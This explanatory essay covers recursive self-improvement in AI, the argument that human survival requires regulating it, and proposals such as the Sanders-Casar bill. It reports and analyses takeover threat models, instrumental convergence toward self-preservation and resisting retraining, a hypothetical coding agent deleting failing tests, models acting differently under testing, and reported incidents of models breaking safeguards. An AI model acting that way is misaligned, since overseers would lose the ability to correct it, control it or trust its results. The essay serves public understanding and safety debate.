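# AI that learns continuously and rebuilds itself: the argument that human survival depends on regulating it

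## What the scenario claims, and how AI systems learn today

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a cycle in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next. Computer scientists have discussed versions of the idea since the 1940s, and it is now central to an argument about public safety. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. In the scenario behind it, an AGI learns from most of what humanity has written, keeps learning while people use it, and redesigns itself faster than anyone can check the result. People who find this scenario credible often conclude that human survival depends on governments imposing binding rules on the developers of such systems in advance.

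Nobody has built a system that does all of this. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses RSI more strictly, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that it had not reached that point and that RSI was not inevitable, but that it could arrive before most institutions were ready. Today's systems do parts of what the scenario describes, but in quite different ways, starting with where a model stores what it has learned.

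### From training text to a frozen model

Most of what a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT can do depends on its weights, the numbers inside the model that store what it has learned. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, sometimes trillions, and they are random at the start of training. The training software gives the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a word or part of one). The software measures the model's error, then adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct word more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words of web pages, books, papers and computer code, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers call this stage pretraining.

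To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well, a model needs something that works like knowledge of chemistry. In this sense, it "absorbs" what people have written. Some detail is lost because the model's weights take up far less space than the text it learns from, so it tends to retain what many documents repeat and blur what only one or two mention. That text also leaves out much of what people know. A good deal of this knowledge is in private files, and nobody ever wrote down much of what a skilled nurse or machinist does.

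A newly pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks that a computer can score, such as writing code that must pass a test. This training adjusts the model's weights in the same way as pretraining, but towards useful and acceptable behaviour. Much of the work on alignment happens at this stage. Alignment means how far a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and society intend.

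When training ends, the company releases a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, and the same weights process every user's text. Companies do this for practical reasons. Safety test results remain valid only if the model stays the same. A malicious user cannot teach a frozen model bad habits that then affect everyone else. Training a network on new material also tends to damage what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When a company wants newer knowledge in the weights, it trains and releases another version.

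A frozen model can still appear to learn. Suppose a father tells a chatbot that his daughter is allergic to peanuts, and a week later he asks it for a birthday cake recipe and gets one without peanuts. The software around the model had saved a line about the allergy in a memory file, and it added that line to his new request. Retrieval works the same way with larger amounts of text. If the father has uploaded the school's forty-page policy on party food, a search program finds the paragraph on nuts and adds that too. The model's weights are the same on both days. If he deletes the line, the model no longer has access to that information, and a different parent who asks the same model for a cake recipe may get one with peanuts.

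If the company had trained the allergy into the weights instead, the training would have made small changes to a vast number of them, with no single line to delete. The changes would affect everyone who used those weights, and they might alter the model's behaviour elsewhere, for instance by making it overly cautious about nuts in general.

Memory files and search tools belong to the scaffold, the software around a model that can change while the weights stay fixed. Continual learning, which popular accounts call learning in real time, happens during use and changes the system lastingly. A growing memory file meets that definition only in a weak sense, because the scaffold is part of the system, but the scenario requires a system that also learns new skills. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts the methods that work during use by how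 long their effects last. When a model criticises and revises its own draft, the benefit ends with the task. Test-time training updates the weights in response to the current query or session, and its effects last for a session. Changes to the scaffold leave the weights alone and can accumulate indefinitely, which makes them the most durable of the three.

### Four meanings of "recreates itself"

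Popular versions of the scenario have the AI "recreate itself", a phrase that covers at least four processes.

The simplest is copying. A model is a set of files, and a system with access to its own weights and enough suitable computers could start a second instance somewhere else. Two copies can do twice the work and are harder to switch off than one, but neither is more capable than the original. Copying is therefore relevant to loss of control, the state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but it contributes to improvement only by increasing the amount of work the system can do.

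A system can also rewrite its scaffold, which Chen and colleagues call the "harness". It includes the standing instructions, tool definitions, memory stores, libraries of saved skills and the code that determines when the agent stops. People can read and edit all of this, and so can the agent, which is why the survey treats rewriting the harness as the most concrete way an agent can change itself. An agent that keeps making mistakes with a certain kind of spreadsheet might write a checklist and a small checking program, save both, and do better the next time. A reviewer could read the changes line by line.

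When a system edits its own weights, it is doing something different from a program rewriting its own code. The code of a language model is fairly short, and much of it is standard. The model's abilities are in the weights, and neither people nor machines can yet read those well enough to make a model generally more capable by picking out numbers and changing them directly. A system that modifies its weights therefore has to do it by training. It generates examples or practice tasks, scores its own attempts, and runs the usual procedure for adjusting the weights on the results. The gains persist, but they are only as good as the scores, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a system that scores its own work badly will train itself on its mistakes.

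The remaining process is building a successor, a new model that an existing AI system helps to design and train. The older system does some or all of the work of an AI researcher, such as proposing designs, writing training code, preparing data and running experiments. This produces a new model with its own weights and leaves the old one unchanged.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires only that models help produce their successors. Each model can be frozen, and no program has to rewrite itself. The "self" that improves is a line of models or, more exactly in current practice, a company with its staff, chips and models. In that loose sense, the cycle is already old. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems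 that create the next. The same article reports Anthropic's figure that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in September 2026, where "leading" meant doing most of a given task from a brief instruction, under human supervision.

The article also notes that the leading companies define RSI differently. Some count any use of AI to help improve models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. An executive who reports progress on RSI and a critic who calls it a catastrophe may therefore be describing different processes rather than disagreeing. It is clearer to use "RSI" for the cycle with any amount of human work in it, and "full RSI" for the case in which AI designs and trains its successors without human involvement.

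Whether a system changes its own weights or builds a successor affects how people can supervise it. People can test a successor after training and before use, while its weights are fixed, though they may skip the test or do it badly. A system that keeps updating its weights during use has no final version to test, so people would have to test it repeatedly as it changes.

Self-improving systems also differ in who decides what counts as "better". Chen and colleagues separate bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside measure such as a test suite or a proof checker, from open-ended self-improvement, where it also changes the measure or the process it uses to improve. Nearly all the papers they collected study the bounded kind. They warn that their evidence is limited because the most advanced work happens inside the leading companies, and outsiders can see only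 what those companies publish.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about a computer then being designed, the mathematician Alan Turing (1947) addressed the objection that machines only do what people instruct them to do. He imagined a machine whose instruction tables (now called programs) could occasionally modify themselves. After the machine had run for some time, its instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet it might still be producing the results its makers wanted, more efficiently than they had foreseen. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work.

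Turing said that the ability to alter instructions gave a machine the mechanism for learning from experience, but that this alone "does not get us very far". He thought a machine would need contact with human beings to adapt to their standards, and that since no man adds very much to the body of knowledge, it was unreasonable to expect more of a machine. He was not predicting runaway self-improvement. In a report the following year, he described an early form of oversight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he proposed to let a self-modifying system run for an appreciable period and then break in, like an inspector of schools, to see what progress it had made. But by 1951 he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and, at some stage, to take control, as quoted in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk &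 Opportunity*.

The idea that self-change could lead to an explosion in intelligence came from Irving John Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most accounts date to 1965, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He meant a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

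The reasoning is mostly sound, but it establishes less than readers often assume. It shows that each machine could improve on human designs, but not how large each further gain would be or how much more work the next one would take. Growth models of self-improvement are meant to estimate those quantities. Good also expected such a machine too early. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes his judgement that it would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

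That collection quotes his most famous line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but leaves out its ending. A book extract on the reading site Bookmate includes the ending, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's hope and the present-day fear come from the same argument, with different guesses about whether the machine will meet that condition. Good thought survival depended on building the machine early, while many who now repeat his reasoning think it depends on not building it until someone can ensure that the condition is met.

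Good did not say how a machine would know that a redesign was an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave an exact answer: it would have to prove it. His design, which takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The designers also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever they know about the environment, and a utility function, which puts a number on how well the machine can expect to do. In the typical case this is the expected sum of all rewards still to come,

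u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the end of the machine's life. The search program produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that u is higher if the machine switches now than if it leaves its code alone. Leaving the code alone includes carrying on with the search, so the proof must also show that switching now beats waiting for something better. A rewrite may replace any part of the software, the proof searcher included.

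Because it needs a proof before each rewrite, the machine has to pass over many real improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some helpful rewrites have no proof. Others have proofs too long to find with the time and memory available. Schmidhuber did not think this should worry anyone, since people could not do much without a proof either. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, because engineers constantly improve AI systems on evidence far short of proof, and nobody knows how to prove that a given change to hundreds of billions of weights will help.

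In practice, developers test changes and keep those that score well. If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine never makes a change that is worse by its original utility function, though it would pursue a badly written function just as reliably. A system that changes itself whenever a test score rises has no comparable guarantee.

The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, defines it as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention, starting from modest abilities and reaching human level or perhaps beyond. The entry treats the starting conditions as the key to success. Yudkowsky himself expected human programmers to do nearly all the improving at first, and the system to contribute substantially only once it was already fairly intelligent. *From Seed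 AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of self-improving software and analyses the limits that computation places on them.

Turing's tables, the Gödel machine and seed AI all involve a single program that rewrites itself, whereas Good described a machine that designs other machines. His is the oldest account of an intelligence explosion and the closest to what AI companies are doing now.

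### The argument in seven premises

The argument for regulation appears in many forms in open letters, news reports and company essays, and the version below has no single author. It lists the steps separately because the evidence for them varies widely.

1. An AI system can absorb most recorded human knowledge.
2. It keeps learning while in use.
3. It can change itself or build a successor.
4. The changes compound faster than people can check them.
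5. The resulting system may have aims that people did not choose and cannot correct.
6. Such a system would threaten human survival.
7. Only binding rules made beforehand can prevent this.

Premise 1 roughly describes pretraining, subject to the reservations about lossy storage and unwritten knowledge. Premise 2 is the one the argument could most easily do without. Frozen models that build successors are enough for premises 3 and 4, so showing that continual learning does not work would not show that an intelligence explosion cannot happen. Premise 2 matters more for the law, because a system that keeps learning may change after a regulator approves it.

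Premise 4 compares the speed of AI improvement with the speed of checking. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Associated Press that as AI does more of the research, the research gets faster, because AI works much more quickly than people do. His point covers only the speed of improvement, and AI might also speed up checking. The premise would not hold if checking kept up with rapid progress, but it could hold even with quite slow progress if nobody was checking properly.

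Premise 5 reverses Good's proviso. Premise 6 requires a system that has bad aims and can also get control of money, machines or people, and keep it when others try to take it back. Without those means, the system would do little harm. Someone could accept the first six premises and still reject premise 7, which makes three claims: that voluntary commitments will not be enough, that rules made after the first disaster would come too late, and that nothing else, such as better alignment research, would be enough without regulation.

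Someone who was 80% confident of each premise and treated them as independent would give the whole argument a probability of about 21%. This calculation is only a caution, because the premises are not independent. For example, if changes compound faster than people can check them, uncorrected aims also become more likely. The case for some regulation also doesn't require the whole argument to be probable. Many people would consider a few per cent risk of extinction reason enough for binding rules, even if other measures could also work.

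People respond to the argument in three main ways. Some want to stop the development of self-improving AI, including Aguirre, who in the interview with Fortune called full autonomy probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Others would slow it down. Anthropic leans that way in its June essay, which Scientific American quotes as wanting the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development while alignment research and social institutions catch up. The rest reject the argument because they do not believe self-improvement would escape human control, or because they expect the proposed rules to do more harm than the danger they address.

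## The case that survival depends on stopping self-improving AI

Among the people who want governments to stop the development of self-improving AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the most certain about what will happen otherwise. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if any group uses methods and understanding like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They think it matters little how careful the builder is, because nobody knows how to give such a system the aims its makers intend.

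The book's fictional account of an AI takeover has had much of the attention. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the story comes with the caveat that it is only an example and that nobody can know how events would go. The case therefore rests on the argument around the story. Self-improvement matters to that argument because it may be the quickest way to get from systems that people can switch off to one that they cannot. But the argument doesn't depend on it, since a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if people had designed every part of it.

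### How training could produce aims nobody chose

Engineers train a model to get a higher score instead of writing its aims into it, and then find out what the resulting model does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as growing an AI rather than crafting one. The score measures only behaviour, so models with different aims get the same score if they behave the same way on the training tasks.

Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests. An agent that has learned to write correct programs will score well, and so will an agent that has learned to get the tests to pass by any available means. While the tests are good and neither agent can alter them, both write much the same code, so the company can't tell them apart by their scores. If the company later gives them access to the folder that holds the tests, the second agent may delete a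 test that it keeps failing, which nobody at the company wanted.

A system can have an "aim" in this sense without having feelings. A chess program aims to win in that it steers towards winning positions and finds another route when its opponent blocks one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to make AI systems more like this over time, because companies reward them for finishing long and difficult tasks, which usually requires getting past obstacles.

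Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who passed on the most genes, and one result was a taste for sugar, which was a good guide to energy-rich food. Their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. An observer who knew only what evolution had selected for would have had trouble predicting either. Yudkowsky and Soares think a trained AI's aims will be just as loosely related to what it was trained to do, and that the mismatch will show only when the system has options it never had in training.

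The analogy leaves out some advantages that developers have over evolution. They can test a model, partly inspect its workings, and retrain it many times, and language models start from text full of human values. But the underlying point does not depend on the analogy, since it applies to any method that scores behaviour. It is uncertain how far the learned aims usually are from the intended ones, and whether a small difference would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would, because a superintelligence would pursue even a slightly wrong aim to an extreme. This is the more doubtful part of their claim. There is evidence of misbehaviour. For example, Common Dreams reported a series of incidents in 2026 in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke their developers' safeguards. But such incidents do not show what a far more capable system would aim for.

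### Why very different aims favour the same behaviour

Suppose an AI system's only aim is to breed wheat that survives drought, which will take ten years. It won't breed the wheat if someone switches it off in the third year or retrains it to pursue something else. More money, computers and land would all help. The same reasoning applies to a system that aims to prove theorems or raise a company's revenue. Very different final aims make the same intermediate steps useful, including staying in operation, keeping one's aims unchanged and acquiring resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

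For a system that builds its own successors, keeping its aims unchanged would also mean giving its successors the same aims. Developers who ask such a system to make the next model safe would be relying on aims they are unsure about.

Instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to seek power or resist intervention, but the system may not act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on the system and its constraints, but denies that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention. A system whose task will end within hours gains little from a takeover. One that expects to lose a fight with its operators has a reason to cooperate, at least for now. Training might also produce a system that gives more weight to accepting correction than to finishing its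 task.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to these points by arguing that companies do not want a system that gives up easily. Companies are paying for agents that can pursue a goal for weeks and work around obstacles, including a supervisor with an off switch. This is a good reply to the suggestion that developers could keep to short, modest tasks. It is less convincing as a reply to the suggestion of training for deference, because companies reward deference too, using the same methods. Someone who thinks those methods successfully instil persistence needs a further reason to think they will fail to instil deference. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two conflict, because persistence is useful in nearly every task, while deference is an exception that the system has to learn separately and apply in situations it has never met.

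### Why the first failure might be the last

Most technology becomes safe because people learn from accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the part that failed, and airlines replace it in the rest of the fleet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this cannot work for a system able to prevent its own correction. Developers can only safely test systems that are too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to do so must therefore behave well in a situation that no earlier test has reproduced, and if it doesn't, nobody may be able to investigate. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can't reach the probe after launch, so a mistake they could have fixed in minutes on the ground can end the mission. Unlike a probe, an AI may also behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it.

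Self-improvement makes this harder, because the model that people tested may be several generations older than the one that matters. Some researchers hope to have AI do the alignment research too, so that safety work keeps pace. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that fully automating this research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people hand over all the remaining alignment work to an AI, building that AI is the last piece of alignment work they do themselves, and that system is either aligned or it is not. Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, would still rather have such a process than start recursive self-improvement without one, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

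The best objection is that progress may be gradual. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, a system that is almost able to take over should try and fail before one that can succeed is built, and people would learn from the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers tend to train away the visible symptom and move on. How much gradual progress reduces the danger depends on the size of each step and on what people do between steps. RSI could make the steps larger and closer together.

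Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the capability of AI systems at time t, meaning their power to bring about serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them, G, grows. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is only shorthand. Control may still be adequate while the gap grows, because there may be plenty of margin left, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. So premise 4 of the argument, that AI improves faster than people can check it, does not by itself imply loss of control, which follows if the margin runs out before anyone reacts.

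If there is a point after which nobody can repair a failure, safety rules have to be in place before anyone reaches it. People who make this argument want the rules to apply well before that point, because it may not be visible in advance. Most safety law, by contrast, was written after disasters such as fires or poisonings.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute supports similar rules but is less certain about the outcome. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable in one narrow area but has no autonomy, so people can use it as a tool. Aguirre wants companies to build more such tools and governments to block systems that have all three properties. Full RSI seems to require all three. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist,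 told the Associated Press that years of experiments in having models train other models had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. In the same Fortune article, Aguirre said that companies are now much closer to those leaps and called the likely result "extremely scary".

Aguirre's version is easier to defend because it requires only that nobody could reliably control the result, not that extinction is nearly certain. But it also depends on a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares don't need, that narrower tools could deliver most of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. If they could not, his policy would mean giving up much more.

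### From loss of control to extinction

The step from loss of control to extinction (premise 6) needs its own argument. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the system kills people without needing to hate them. They die as a by-product when it uses the planet's energy and materials for something else on an industrial scale, or as a precaution, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. The chapter "We'd Lose" addresses whether the system could succeed. According to *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website, the chapter covers how an AI "stuck inside a computer" could threaten anyone and whether the scenario needs technology that physics rules out.

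Sienicki and Sienicki treat this step more cautiously. They use failure-mode analysis, a method from engineering, to examine how each barrier against a disaster might fail. They do not assume that anyone will build AGI, and they give no probability of extinction. They also distinguish three outcomes that people often treat as one. In human extinction, everyone is dead. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, people may even be prosperous, but they have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it.

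They set out a sequence of stages for outcomes caused by a catastrophe. The table lists each stage with an example of something that could interrupt it.

| Stage | What must hold | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A system has the ability, autonomy and access to do great harm, and it keeps running | Developers notice during testing, or withhold access |
| Real-world effects | Its actions have serious consequences outside the company that runs it | Banks, laboratories and network operators refuse its requests |
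| Spread | The harm reaches many institutions or countries, perhaps because they depend on the same models | Institutions use different systems and keep manual backups |
| Failed intervention | People do not notice, agree or act in time | Operators shut down data centres or cut their connections |
| Catastrophe | The damage is on the scale of a whole civilisation | Reserves of food, power and medicine limit the harm |
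| Failed recovery | No surviving group can preserve or rebuild what is needed | Remote or well-supplied communities survive |

The order is only illustrative. Some stages could happen together, and human misuse or a careless company could start a disaster partway through the sequence. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each transition needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does not support the others.

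That evidence is very uneven. Conitzer regards the risk that current AI poses to computer security as undeniable after several hacking events in 2026, which supports the early stages. The last stage is supported only by reasoning. People live on every continent in very different circumstances, and some have survived every plague, war and famine so far. The main reason to think an AI catastrophe might be different is that a capable system with a reason to remove people could keep searching for survivors, which a plague does not do, and could adapt when they hid. The system would need to have that reason and to maintain its own equipment for years, and neither follows from loss of control alone.

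Permanent disempowerment could happen without any disaster. Governments and companies might hand over more and more decisions because AI makes better ones, until nobody understands the arrangements well enough to take control back. This requires fewer physical steps than extinction and is arguably more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki note, however, that delegation alone is not enough to cause permanent disempowerment, because people can reverse course as long as they keep the right to decide and can replace the systems they rely on.

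### How the probabilities multiply

A long chain of steps tends to look improbable, and multiplying the probabilities seems to confirm the impression. The rule for a chain of five steps, A₁ to A₅, is

P(all five) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₅ given A₁ to A₄)

Suppose a system is already dangerous and out of control, so only the last five stages in the table remain. An analyst considers each stage separately and gives it a 55% chance of happening, a figure invented for this example. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.05, so the analyst concludes that there is a 5% chance of all five happening.

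This is correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that one step makes the others neither more nor less likely. Suppose instead that the 55% was an average over two possibilities. There is an even chance that the system is only moderately capable, in which case each step has a probability of 20%, and an even chance that it is vastly capable, in which case each step has a probability of 90%. Taken one at a time, the steps still look like 55%. The probability of all five, however, is

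½ × 0.2⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.295

or about 30%, six times the first answer. Every step that happens is evidence that the system is vastly capable, and this makes the next one more likely. The successive conditional probabilities are about 55%, 77%, 87%, 89% and 90%.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the result. If serious harm in several countries frightened governments into shutting down data centres, the chance that intervention fails once harm has spread might be 10% instead of 55%. With the other four steps left at 55%, the combined probability falls below 1%.

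Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a skeptical-sounding probability, and multiplying these into a tiny number while ignoring how the steps are connected. People do make this mistake. The opposite mistake is as easy to make with a vivid story, because each event seems to lead naturally to the next and the reader stops asking what could have interrupted the sequence. The probability of one chain of events is also not the total risk, since other routes may lead to the same end.

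### Whether the physical world would slow it down

Much of the disagreement over these probabilities seems to come from people imagining different outcomes. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where a working group tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing security holes in existing software to ensuring that the AI would not send out space probes to take over most of the universe. Conitzer concluded that the group's members had different outcomes in mind, assuming RSI did not fizzle out, and he sorted these outcomes into three levels.

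The mildest level is a stronger version of today's digital AI. It breaks into computer systems and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through existing connections. At the next level, AI acts directly in the physical world, running robot factories and building new ones, while still reasoning in terms people can follow. At the most extreme level, people no longer understand what is happening. Conitzer compares their position to that of a dog whose owner asks whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog cannot give useful feedback on that question. Even if an AI at this level were willing to accept correction, people might be unable to give it any that helped.

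Conitzer does not know how anyone would show which level is likely, and doubts that many people have thought about it. The extinction argument is easiest to follow at the level of physical action, where a system could build what it needs and replace the people it depends on. At the digital level, a system would have to act through people or machines they control.

Anthropic appears to expect something fairly close to the digital level. In a passage Conitzer quotes from its June essay, the company wrote that achieving RSI would not by itself suggest an immediate change in industrial production. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. For most people, the pace of change would depend on bottlenecks like these. If that is right, people would have years to notice that something was going wrong.

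Those who fear extinction reply that a capable system could act through people rather than wait for robots. It could hire contractors by email, order parts from ordinary suppliers and pay laboratories to do work whose purpose they did not know. It could also design something useful and let people build it. Conitzer mentions the film *Contact* (1997), in which people build a machine from alien plans without understanding the science behind it. He also observes that the actions in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story are fairly mundane, presumably to keep it accessible and convincing.

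The bottlenecks also differ in whom they slow down. Drug trials take years because doctors need to know that a drug helps and does not harm, and a system indifferent to harm would not need to know that. Fixed election dates constrain only those who seek power by winning elections. Building a factory takes time whatever the builder's intentions, because concrete has to set and machines have to be delivered. An AI system needs chips and electricity, which large numbers of human workers supply. If it killed those workers before it could replace them, it would soon stop running.

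Physical constraints probably rule out the fastest scenarios, in which a system escapes and kills everyone within days, unless it finds a way to replace human industry that nobody has thought of. Slower scenarios remain possible. A system that needed human cooperation for ten years would have a reason to be helpful for that long, and people might willingly build the power stations and automated factories it would need to do without them. The delay would protect people only if they could detect the problem while they were still able to act on it.

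### The rules this side wants

The broadest call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. That is reasonable in a petition, but a law would have to specify it.

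Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI want an international treaty that puts the most powerful AI chips under monitoring, and they accept that governments might have to destroy a data centre that violated it, as a last resort. Under a draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are about twenty times higher. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because they would let developers build better models each year without exceeding the limit. These measures would work only if inspectors could detect cheating.

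In the United States, the main proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

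The bill would also temporarily halt work on advanced AI, which its sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, about half the estimated number used to train GPT-4. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

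Several provisions deal directly with self-improvement. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on AI that displays "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans and the capacity to modify its own functions. In a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said that the bill would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which describes full RSI. In Stan's account, an AI's ability to change its own functions is a warning sign for regulators, which is much milder than a ban. The difference matters because many ordinary agents already rewrite parts of their own scaffold. A strict reading of the ban might cover an agent that saves a new checklist for itself, while a loose one might miss a system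 that prepares the training data for its successor.

The definition of superintelligence is also hard to apply. An early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. The version they introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance. There is no agreed test for distinguishing AGI from superintelligence, and nobody can safely let a system try to disempower humanity to find out whether it can. The limit on training operations is easier to measure, but it is of little use for judging a finished model that improves through better scaffolding.

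Some supporters of the bill are less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) includes statements from employees of AI companies who back the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and says "we shouldn't be playing such games."

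They do mostly agree that slowing down is not enough. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI objected that this was too fast and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that approving models case by case will fail, Common Dreams reported. They said neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. If they are right, this is a serious problem for any law that relies on testing, and also for the Sanders-Casar bill, which would end its pause by setting up a department to review models.

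Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported on 2 December that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. A Democratic majority makes hearings and a vote more likely, but to become law the bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, Roll Call reported.

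## The case for slowing self-improvement by law

Other people who take the danger seriously think a ban would be a mistake. They believe developers can make self-improving AI safe enough if they have time to find and fix its faults, and that the law should make every leading company take that time. The best-known advocate of this position is Dario Amodei, who wants the law to slow down his own company, Anthropic, along with the others.

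Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of an AI disaster depends on people's choices, including how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it holds the model back when something seems wrong. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think that care makes little difference.

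### From the option of a pause to a slowdown

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that more time would probably be a good thing, but it did not yet ask anyone to slow down. It warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It therefore wanted the option of a pause to come with a way for each developer to verify that the others had stopped. With such verification, it expected to slow down or pause when other leading developers did. Any agreement would have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. A company could pause on its own immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change which company was in front.

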